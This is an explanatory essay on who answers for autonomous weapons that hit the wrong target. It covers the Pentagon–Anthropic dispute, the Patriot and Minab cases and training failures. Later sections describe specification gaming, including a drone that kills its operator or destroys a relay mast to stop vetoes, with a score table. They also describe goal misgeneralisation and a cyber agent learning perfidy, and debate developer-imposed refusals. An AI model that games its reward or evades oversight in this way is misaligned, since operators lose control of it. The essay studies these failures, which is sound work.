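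The directive also sets a standard for ordinary operation. In 2012 it required a weapon to complete its attacks within a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commander and operator. Since 2023 the weapon must also keep to the geographic area and other relevant constraints that they intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or ask an operator for more input. The deceived drone fails this standard because it strikes outside the marked area, even though its own position data place it inside. The refusing drone ends its attack when it could have carried out its users' intentions. Someone watching from the ground could not tell it from a drone that stopped, as the directive requires, because it couldn't carry them out.

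The directive also covers outsiders, and the wording changed between versions. In 2012 the Department of Defense wanted to prevent "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and in 2023 it wanted to prevent "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The older phrase fits the case in which the enemy takes over the drone but not the one in which the enemy deceives it, because there the enemy never controls the aircraft. The newer phrase covers both, and probably the planted fault as well. Neither version defines an unauthorised party. An enemy hacker is obviously one, but a company hired by the ministry to write the software is harder to classify, because it is authorised to shape how the drone behaves but perhaps not to rule out attacks that the ministry wants. In June 2026 the government ordered another update of the directive, which could change any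 of this wording.

### A company that sets limits

The closest real counterpart to the refusing version is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out its history in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon allowed many uses, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

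In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, which is a claim about what the law ought to cover. On autonomous weapons, he said the company did not yet consider Claude reliable enough for the work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Manufacturers routinely make claims of this kind about their products.

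On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but insisted that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a supplier whose products endanger national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formalised it in early March under two statutes, from 2010 and 2018, so the company had to fight it in two courts.

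A contract can limit what a system does, though users can break it and answer for that later. Monitoring software can also block the system, or the developer can train the limit into the model, as the company did with the refusing drone. In the dispute, Lin found that the limit on autonomous weapons was "purely contractual", and that Anthropic could neither enforce it by technical means nor see how the department used the model. Monitoring on the government version could record risk scores but not intervene, and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The case record doesn't show Claude breaking off an attack.

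Anthropic trains other limits into its models. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, noted that the company had blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and that it trains Claude to follow a constitution the company wrote. These limits sometimes got in the way of government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. According to Lin, the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly with the agency to fix the problem.

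### Two courts on the same supplier

The 2010 statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or otherwise subvert it. In August 2026 Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She read the statute as a law against covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Asking awkward questions or insisting on conditions does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

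She also found that the government's account of the danger kept changing. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, first declared that the company might alter Claude or switch it off in the middle of an operation. When Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the department had installed it, the government cited the risk of a "poisoned" update instead. But Claude does not update itself. Each new version is a separate model, which the department and its contractors test before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and then argued only that it could not trust this company. The day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and that it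 had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand.

The 2018 Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, gave three grounds for the department's concern. Anthropic admits that it encodes restrictions into Claude, those restrictions had stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The department was therefore unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". That phrase refers to the department's intentions,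 whereas a model that declines a task Anthropic has ruled out is doing what Anthropic intended.

Much depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority read the word as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the motive, so training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. Katsas accepted that the company acted "with noble intentions", according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report from the conservative website RedState. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its contractual restrictions through training, so a critical defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". On this reasoning, the department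 could reasonably fear that the company would one day build the refusing drone, although it did not exist.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the model after delivery. According to the law firm, the court relied on the training itself and on updates that the company could in theory push. This is the weakest part of the majority's factual reasoning, because any supplier of an AI model trains it and could send a worse version next time. Anthropic did stand apart in one way, because it had said in advance which uses it would not allow.

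Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The National Law Review reports that she applied a principle courts often use, reading a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she thought it covers only manipulation meant to subvert or deceive. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government brand any contractor a security threat for enforcing lawful terms that an official dislikes. The article adds that a software firm that can cut off a customer who doesn't pay could be "denying" the government a product, and a firm that sends out updates could be "manipulating" a product.

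The two rulings can stand together, since the majority agreed that the 2010 statute requires hostile intent and the 2018 one does not. Anthropic won a permanent injunction in California, and the other designation stays in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing mainly that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of wide importance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour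 of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The case for each side

The government's best argument is that commanders need systems they can rely on in combat. A crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, and if its defence system doesn't fire because of a rule the supplier added, the crew dies, however good the supplier's motive. Testing may not reveal the problem beforehand. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. There is also a democratic argument. Voters can remove a president who fights badly, and Congress can change the law, but neither can vote out a company's executives. By demanding permission for all *lawful* uses, the department accepted the limits set by elected bodies and rejected only those added by a supplier.

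The government could also cite Michael's testimony that, during negotiations in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is right, the company was asking for something close to a place in the chain of command, at least for the uses that limit covered. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

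Anthropic's best argument is that a buyer who knows about a limit can plan around it. The company stated its two restrictions in the contract, explained them in months of emails, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted a product without them. Several were available, and Hegseth himself had said that other vendors raised no such concerns. If the department thought Claude unsuitable for missile defence, it could buy another product for that purpose. A designation goes much further, because it also stops other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. On autonomous weapons, the company was also warning that its own product might make mistakes, which is different from seizing control of military operations.

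The crane comparison also shows the limits of the argument. Some cranes have a limiter that cuts the power when the load is too heavy. The limiter is a safety device if the manual describes it, but a hazard if the site crew discovers it with a load hanging over the street. The majority was right that the manufacturer's good intentions make no difference to the people below at that moment. But it gave less weight to the manual, which determines whether that situation arises.

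How to classify the refusing drone depends on whether the ministry knew about its limit. If the company disclosed that the software breaks off near people on foot, and the ministry bought it anyway, then command accepted that limit, just as it accepted the known-error drone's five mistakes in 1,000. The drone has frustrated its commander but is still behaving as the ministry chose, and someone at the ministry should have told the commander about the limit. If the company hid the limit, the army's own drone is carrying out an outsider's purpose. That is close to the planted-fault version, with the supplier as the tamperer, even though no ambulance burns. The commander sees only a drone turning for home and can't tell which case it is.

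NSPM-11, a US presidential memorandum on national security, guards against the vendor and the adversary in one clause. This is understandable for someone who depends on a weapon, because an outsider has overruled the commander whether a hostile hacker or a contractor stops the drone. But the remedies differ. A government deals with an enemy through encryption and counterintelligence. These don't help against a company that has written its conditions into the contract, so the government needs to negotiate or buy elsewhere. A rule that names both dangers together encourages officials to use the harsher remedy against the milder problem. Henderson made this complaint about her colleagues' reading of the 2018 statute.

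### A system told to break the law

The Anthropic dispute was about uses that the government considered lawful. The ordered version is harder. Suppose this drone also has a built-in rule against attacking ambulances, but the commander puts them on the list anyway. The drone recognises an ambulance and breaks off the attack.

There is a good argument for calling the drone's refusal obedience. The commander's authority comes from the law, which does not permit an order to attack an ambulance full of wounded people. In many armies a soldier must refuse a plainly criminal order, and under international criminal law having been ordered to commit such a crime is generally no defence. On this view the drone did what a good soldier would do. Even the Pentagon's position in its quarrel with Anthropic is consistent with such a refusal, because Hegseth demanded access to the company's models for every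 *lawful* purpose, and killing an ambulance crew is not lawful.

However, the drone has not considered the law at all. It has a label, "ambulance", and a rule attached to the label. The law is more complicated than the rule. An ambulance that soldiers use to carry ammunition to the front can lose its protection, usually after a warning, and the drone would spare it regardless. An enemy who learned of the rule could paint red crosses on armoured vehicles. And the software makes mistakes in this direction too. Suppose it recognises 99 per cent of ambulances correctly, takes 1 per cent of armoured vehicles for ambulances, and works in an area where one vehicle in 200 is an ambulance and the rest are armoured. The share of its refusals that really protect an ambulance is then

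$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.005}{0.99 \times 0.005 + 0.01 \times 0.995} \approx 0.33$$

Two out of three refusals would spare an armoured vehicle. Most people would accept this, since a surviving enemy vehicle can be attacked again, while the death of an ambulance crew is irreversible. But a commander whose troops face those vehicles may disagree, and somebody has to make the choice deliberately.

A soldier who doubts an order can also ask about it. Similarly, the directive allows a weapon that cannot carry out its users' intentions to seek more input from an operator. This works well when the order contains a mistake. If a clerk copied the wrong line into the target list, for example, the drone can report that the target is an ambulance, and the commander can correct the list. It doesn't help when the commander wants the ambulance destroyed, because the drone is then seeking input from the person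 who intends the crime. The rule can prevent crimes as well as mistakes only if the commander cannot switch it off.

Whether the refusal is a defect depends on who put the rule there and who holds the override. If the ministry wrote the rule to apply the law of war and kept the override for itself, the drone is obeying the ministry over the commander, and the commander has departed from the army's intentions. The ministry can use its legal review to check the rules on what a weapon refuses to attack as well as the list of what it attacks. US policy requires such a review before a weapon enters service. The 2012 version let the Department of Defense waive senior officials' approval in urgent cases, but not the legal review that formed part of that approval. The department left that exception out of the waiver clause in 2023, although a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews of all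 such weapons.

If the developer added the rule on its own initiative, the result in the ordered version is just as good, because the ambulance survives. But the drone is obeying a company's view of what should happen, which here agrees with the law. In the refusing version, a company's view stops an attack that the law permits. A commander has no reason to treat the developer as a higher authority just because it was right about the ambulance.

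The ministry itself may give the unlawful order, with its lawyers' approval, under rules of engagement that permit it, and with the agreement of everybody in the chain of command. Then the ranking of goal-setters fails, because the authorities that should have enforced the law have abandoned it, and a limit that the developer trained into the system may be the only thing that can stop the drone. In an essay that the government later put into the record of the California case, Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies". The risk of an unlawful order from the ministry is the strongest reason for wanting developers to set limits that a government cannot remove. Governments object that a company able to stop a criminal ministry could also stop a lawful one, and that it would have to decide which it is dealing with years before the drone takes off.

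## Weapons that hit the wrong target while working as designed

An engineer who examines the drone after it has hit the ambulance may find nothing broken. In the ordered version, the drone worked through its target list correctly. In the known-error version, it made a mistake of a kind predicted in its documentation. Reporting that "the system failed" would be false in the first case and incomplete in the second.

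A strike on the wrong target can be intended harm, an error within a rate that somebody accepted in advance, the result of using the weapon in untested conditions, or a malfunction, and each leaves different evidence.

| Explanation | What people had decided | What an investigator would find |
|---|---|---|
| Intended harm | To attack this object, or a class that includes it | The ambulance on the target list, and a correct identification in the drone's log |
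| Accepted error | To use a weapon with a known rate of mistakes | A wrong identification, in conditions that the tests covered |
| Untested use | To use the weapon where nobody had measured its mistakes | A wrong identification in snow, for example, when all the test flights took place in summer |
| Malfunction | To use a weapon in working order | A cracked lens or a corrupted file, so that this drone no longer matched its design |

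Investigators can check for a malfunction by flying a second drone of the same model, with the same settings, past a similar ambulance many times. If it makes the mistake at about the rate given in the documents, the cause is in the design and not in the drone that crashed. One flight proves little, because software that errs five times in 1,000 will probably get the next ambulance right. The test cannot distinguish a known error from a goal that the software acquired unnoticed in training, because either would be present in every copy of the drone.

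Investigators need the test records to tell an accepted error from an untested use, because the drone's log looks the same in both cases. If the testers flew the drone only in summer, their error rate of five in 1,000 applies only to summer. A commander who launches it in snow accepts a risk of unknown size and cannot cite that rate afterwards as a defence.

A commander can intend harm to ambulances without naming them as targets. Suppose the commander orders the drone to attack every vehicle on a road, knowing that ambulances use it. If the drone hits one, the log will show a correctly recognised vehicle, and the commander can truthfully say that nobody mentioned ambulances. But the order included them, and the drone could have departed from it only by sparing a vehicle.

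### Ten wrong strikes in 500 launches

Suppose that each launch has a 2 per cent chance of ending in a wrong strike. The known-error drone could easily reach that figure. At its documented rate of five errors in 1,000, a drone that passes four ambulances on a flight has a chance of $1 - 0.995^4$, or about 2 per cent, of attacking one of them. An army launches 500 of these drones in a campaign. If the launches are independent, meaning that a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another more likely, the expected number of wrong strikes is $500 \times 0.02 = 10$. The chance of at least one is

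$$1 - 0.98^{500} \approx 0.99996$$

or 99.996 per cent. There is about a 96 per cent chance that the total falls between 4 and 16.

Before the first launch, a staff officer can use the error rate and the number of launches, both of which the army chose or accepted, to estimate how many ambulances will be hit. Each of these strikes will be an unintended engagement as US policy defines it, and nobody can know which ambulances will be hit or on which day, although the approximate total is predictable.

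Eliminating wrong strikes entirely is hard. For an even chance of completing 500 launches without one, the error rate per launch would have to be about 0.14 per cent. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a drone meets this rate would take roughly 2,200 test flights in a row with no mistake.

The assumption of independence also matters, because all 500 drones carry the same software and share its weaknesses. Suppose the software is perfect in clear weather but hits the wrong object on 20 per cent of launches in fog, and there is fog on one day in ten. The average error rate is still 2 per cent. If the army launches all 500 drones on a day it picks without looking at the weather, there is a 90 per cent chance of no wrong strikes and a 10 per cent chance of about 100. The expected number is still ten, but at least one wrong strike is no longer almost certain. An army that knows about the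 fog can wait for clear weather, and if it launches anyway, the documented average does not excuse the wrong strikes.

"The system erred" is an honest description of a single strike, because the software did mislabel the ambulance. As a description of the whole campaign, it leaves out the most important fact, which is that the army had expected about as many errors as occurred. A spokesman who said only that the software had misidentified ten ambulances would mislead the public, even though the statement was true.

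Foreseeing a result differs from intending it, which is a serious objection to treating the ten strikes as something the army chose. A government that builds a motorway can estimate how many people will die on it without intending those deaths. The commander in the known-error version would be glad if every ambulance got through, whereas the commander in the ordered version would send another drone. This difference is why the two versions deserve different names. But to explain a year's deaths on a motorway, people look at the speed limit and the crash barriers, which somebody decided on, rather than saying that the cars erred. Drivers also choose to use the road, whereas the ambulance crews never agreed to the 2 per cent.

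The army might also reply that the alternative was worse, for instance that artillery would have hit fifteen ambulances. If so, 2 per cent may have been the right choice. The army would then be justifying its decision, which it avoids doing when it says "the system erred". Whether a commander who launches knowing these figures commits a crime is a separate question, which depends on what criminal law requires a person to have known and intended.

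### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died later of their wounds. In a New York Times investigation published in August, Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the people who examined the wreckage concluded that nobody had been steering the drone.

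According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, an operator probably programmed the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As the drone approached, its software probably searched the camera picture for the kinds of object it had learned to recognise and chose one to hit, probably propane tanks. Until then, both sides had used machine vision at scale only to keep track of a target that an operator had already chosen. The drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

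Investigators found cameras on the drones that struck the city, but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module was not encrypted, so their experts could examine its stored terrain images, which help a drone stay on course, and identify from its code what kinds of target the software had been trained to attack.

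These findings are not equally strong. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report, notes that a missing antenna does not prove that a drone chooses its target, because it could be flying a preprogrammed route. The code is much better evidence, but the experts who read it work for one side in the war. The reporters saw and photographed modules in two other drones, which had failed to explode, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed three people. That drone hit a wall, so the impact does not show what target it had selected. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that, if the findings are confirmed, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such software. The drone could probably choose its own target, but what it chose in its last seconds is inferred from the code.

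If the Ukrainian account is right, the drone missed the propane tanks it was sent to hit. Had it hit them, it would have blown them up at a petrol station in a city, with people nearby, so whoever sent it had already accepted deaths of this kind or wanted them. Ukrainian services told reporters that the targets of these trials included petrol stations, pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. This puts the case closer to the ordered version than to a machine that went out of control, although nobody outside the Russian forces knows whether the aim was to burn fuel or to kill civilians.

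### Ten drones and no recording

Ukraine may have used such weapons earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported in June on a test two years before, described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. Ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which software searched for and attacked targets. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian account of the report, adds that the operators had no video and could not intervene. The unit then sent piloted drones, which found a few dead soldiers and a destroyed lorry.

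The support for this claim is thin. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* notes that no recording shows the drones attacking and that the unit inferred the attack from the bodies. Artillery or other drones on the front line could also have killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy supplied the technology but did not supervise the test, and a drone maker benefits from stories about how deadly its products are. He dated the test only to a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the large one around Bakhmut took place in 2023, three years before he spoke. The technology existed and nothing published contradicts him, so the test may well have happened, but the deaths are much less certain.

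People at the same press event said that the government forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, and an officer from another unit said that his regiment always keeps an operator in control. But in July the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the New York Times that Ukraine had been testing weapons in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets. According to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, he said the weapons attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. The ban must have had exceptions or have lapsed by then.

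"We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said of the goal, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. If the task is to destroy whatever the software finds in an area, then a medic or a farmer whom the drone kills there is not a wrong target by the standard of the order, and the army could report an error rate of zero. An error rate is therefore meaningful only when the order distinguishes between what a drone may hit and what it must spare. The piloted drones that arrive later can count bodies but can't always show who the dead were.

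### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the best-documented strikes on the wrong target involve the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the system had misclassified White's aircraft as a ballistic missile.

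In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence summarised the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry into the Tornado case. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The Patriot sent the radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but got no answer, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

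The Patriot's computer had applied its rule correctly. The criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the army should have narrowed them to the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also criticised the crew's training, which had concentrated on recognising general threats and not on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew less than they should have about other aircraft in the area. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

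In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance over the whole war. Its explanation relies on the same arithmetic as the 500 launches. Patriot units faced nine enemy ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft, more than 4,000 for each missile. About 60 units were watching, so they observed friendly aircraft perhaps millions of times, and even a very unlikely mistake could be expected to happen. With two million observations and a one-in-a-million error rate, for example, the expected number of mistakes would be two.

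The task force also found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. This suited the war its designers had in mind, with heavy missile attacks and no time to think, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Tornado shootdown was therefore mainly a case of untested use, made worse by a malfunction in the aircraft. Nobody had accepted the loss of two friendly aircraft per war as a normal error rate. The computer put the wrong label on the jet, but people had written the criteria, designed the training and sent the battery into action without its radios. A person also decided to fire, but this did not prevent the error because the crew's main source of information was the computer's mistaken label.

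### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 175, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the number of children killed at 123 or more. A Tomahawk is not an autonomous weapon, because it flies to a place that planners have chosen. Both missiles hit the place they were sent to, which people had labelled as a target.

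Many people blamed AI. *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that a US military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. An AI wrote that summary, and later reporting on the Pentagon's investigation does not support it. Former military officials had already told the news site Semafor in March that humans had made the mistake, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026).

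The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an Iranian military force. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes how the Americans missed the change. By 2017 satellite pictures showed walls separating the school from the compound, and pictures from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database for choosing targets. That database still listed the site as military seven years later.

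The AI system involved was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which collects intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets. The Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Officials familiar with the investigation said some Central Command staff expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence, but it didn't. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true if staff relied on Maven for a check that nobody had built into it.

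Intelligence specialists, lawyers and commanders also reviewed the target. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains, confidence that the site was military stayed high at each stage because every reviewer worked from the same wrong record. Reviews help most when the reviewers' mistakes are independent. If five reviewers each independently caught 80 per cent of mistakes, only $0.2^5$, or about three in 10,000, would get past all of them. If all five trust one database, an error in it can get past them all. The staff who assess the danger to civilians were best placed to check other sources, but the Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

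There is no evidence that an AI system chose the school or that Maven malfunctioned. Anonymous officials are the only sources for the claim that the speed Maven allowed and the trust staff placed in it made a human mistake harder to catch, but the claim is reasonably well supported. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its report, which officials had for months described as nearly complete. In October they were planning to withhold it until at least after the November elections.

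None of the four explanations fits the missiles. Planners meant to destroy that building and did so, but they were wrong about what it was. The equivalent in the drone example is a commander who chooses to attack an ambulance garage because it is labelled a barracks on an old map. Such a mistake does not clear the people who made it. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in another town. In *Don’t blame AI for the Iran school bombing*, letters to the Guardian, Lawton and Mellor object that the phrase "AI error" removes the human from the sentence. At Minab, the phrase leaves out nearly everyone who played an important part, including the officials who never connected two databases.

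Nobody is known to have measured how many records in the targeting database were out of date before planners used it for more than 1,000 strikes in a day. If one in 100 were, about ten of those strikes would have hit the wrong place. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and it has already found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the matter.

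## Departures that come from training

In the learned-shortcut version, the drone hit the ambulance because the ambulance was driving in a convoy. Nobody had put ambulances on the target list or interfered with the drone, and its camera worked. Honest engineers who label every picture correctly can still produce such a drone. Suppose they train it on 5,000 pictures of armoured vehicles and 5,000 of civilian ones. In these pictures, 4,975 of the armoured vehicles are driving in convoy, but only 25 of the civilian ones are, so a vehicle in convoy is 199 times as likely to be armoured as civilian. Shape is a weaker clue because dust and camouflage often hide it, and a vehicle with a civilian shape is only 19 times as likely to be civilian as armoured.

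If the clues are independent, a network that has learned both will give an ambulance in a convoy this probability of being armoured:

$$\frac{199}{199+19}\approx 0.91$$

At a threshold of 0.90, the drone attacks the ambulance. It ignores a tank driving alone in plain view because it assigns the tank a probability of only 0.09. A threshold of 0.97 would spare this ambulance, but the drone would still attack one so muddy that it looked armoured. With the higher threshold, nobody would have found out about the convoy rule.

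Ordinary tests may not reveal the rule either. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which developers split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test pictures then have the same convoy pattern as the training pictures. Of 1,000 test ambulances, about five will be in a convoy, and the software will attack those five. The documented error rate will be five in 1,000, the same as for the known-error drone. At the front, where perhaps 300 in 1,000 ambulances drive in convoy, the real rate would be sixty times higher.

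### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in use. Colijn and Podar give the example of a surveillance drone that is supposed to track enemy movements but starts following humanitarian aid convoys, which takes it away from real threats.

The fault is in the goal the system learned. The engineers asked for armoured vehicles, and every label was right. The pictures are also part of the specification, and they left open whether the engineers meant armour or convoys. The remedy still differs from that for a badly written goal, because there are no wrong labels to correct. The engineers need new pictures in which armoured vehicles drive alone and civilian ones drive in convoy.

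A learned shortcut also differs from incompetence. A drone confused by snow makes many kinds of mistakes, whereas the convoy drone reliably finds convoys and hits them accurately, and this skill makes its wrong goal more dangerous.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming happens when a system scores well on the goal as written in a way the goal's author did not want. When the score comes from training by trial and error, people often call this reward hacking. In Colijn and Podar's example, an army uses a weapon to reduce the number of enemy fighters in an area and measures success by how little gunfire its sensors detect. The weapon starts to attack every source of loud noise, including building sites and fireworks. It has learned the goal as written, but that goal is wrong, and more training on the same score would make the behaviour worse.

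The best-known military example is a thought experiment. In June 2023 the Guardian reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had described a drone that earned points for destroying enemy air defences. When the operator stopped some of its attacks, it killed the operator. When it was told not to do that, it destroyed the control tower that relayed the operator's orders. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) reports that an Air Force spokesperson denied running any such simulation and that Hamilton said he had meant a thought experiment, though he still called the result "a plausible outcome".

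A drone trained to maximise a score could plausibly learn to attack its own side, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten radar sites are worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes strikes on three. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that destroys all ten sites earns 100, because the score does not account for vetoes. If a veto physically blocks the weapon, the drone can get the last 30 points only by keeping vetoes from arriving, which it can do by killing the operator. If the engineers add a 50-point penalty for harming the operator, this strategy earns only 50 points, less than obeying. But the vetoes travel through a radio mast, and the drone can still earn 100 by destroying the mast, which carries no penalty.

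| What the drone does | Original score | With a 50-point penalty for harming the operator | With a further 20-point deduction for each vetoed site destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the vetoes | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator and destroys all ten sites | 100 | 50 | −10 |
| Destroys the mast and all ten sites | 100 | 100 | 40 |

Destroying the mast raises the drone's score even if it uses one of the drone's ten missiles, because hitting nine sites still scores 90. The engineers could penalise destroying the mast, but they would also have to anticipate every other way of blocking vetoes, such as flying behind a hill where the radio doesn't reach. The repair in the last column is better because it removes the reason to block vetoes. It works only if the simulator counts every veto the operator gave, including those the drone never received. Otherwise, destroying the mast scores 100 again.

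This drone perfectly follows the goal set by its score but defies the operator's orders. A soldier who blew up his own side's mast to earn a bounty would know that he was disobeying, but the drone was trained only on a score, in which a veto means 30 points not earned. The drone is rogue by the test of whether anyone meant the system to behave as it did, since even the engineer who wrote the score would be horrified. But the mistake is in the score, and an inquiry that only classified the drone as rogue would miss it.

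Wood draws a calmer lesson from the story. Armies test weapons to find such behaviour, and if every bad result leads to calls to abandon a project, developers will learn to hide bad results. He adds that armies want machines that find their own way round obstacles, so the drone's resourcefulness was partly what they had hoped for. The danger also has a practical limit, because a drone can learn to destroy masts in a simulator only if somebody has included a mast that can be shot at.

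### The Red Cross emblem

Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese describe how a system could learn by itself to break the law. Armies increasingly use AI agents to defend computer networks because attacks come too fast for people to respond. According to the Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025), a summary of their argument, such an agent could discover that an attack stops when the network poses as a Red Cross website, because the enemy believes the site is real and wants to avoid hitting a humanitarian target. The agent would then repeat the tactic, perhaps before any human noticed.

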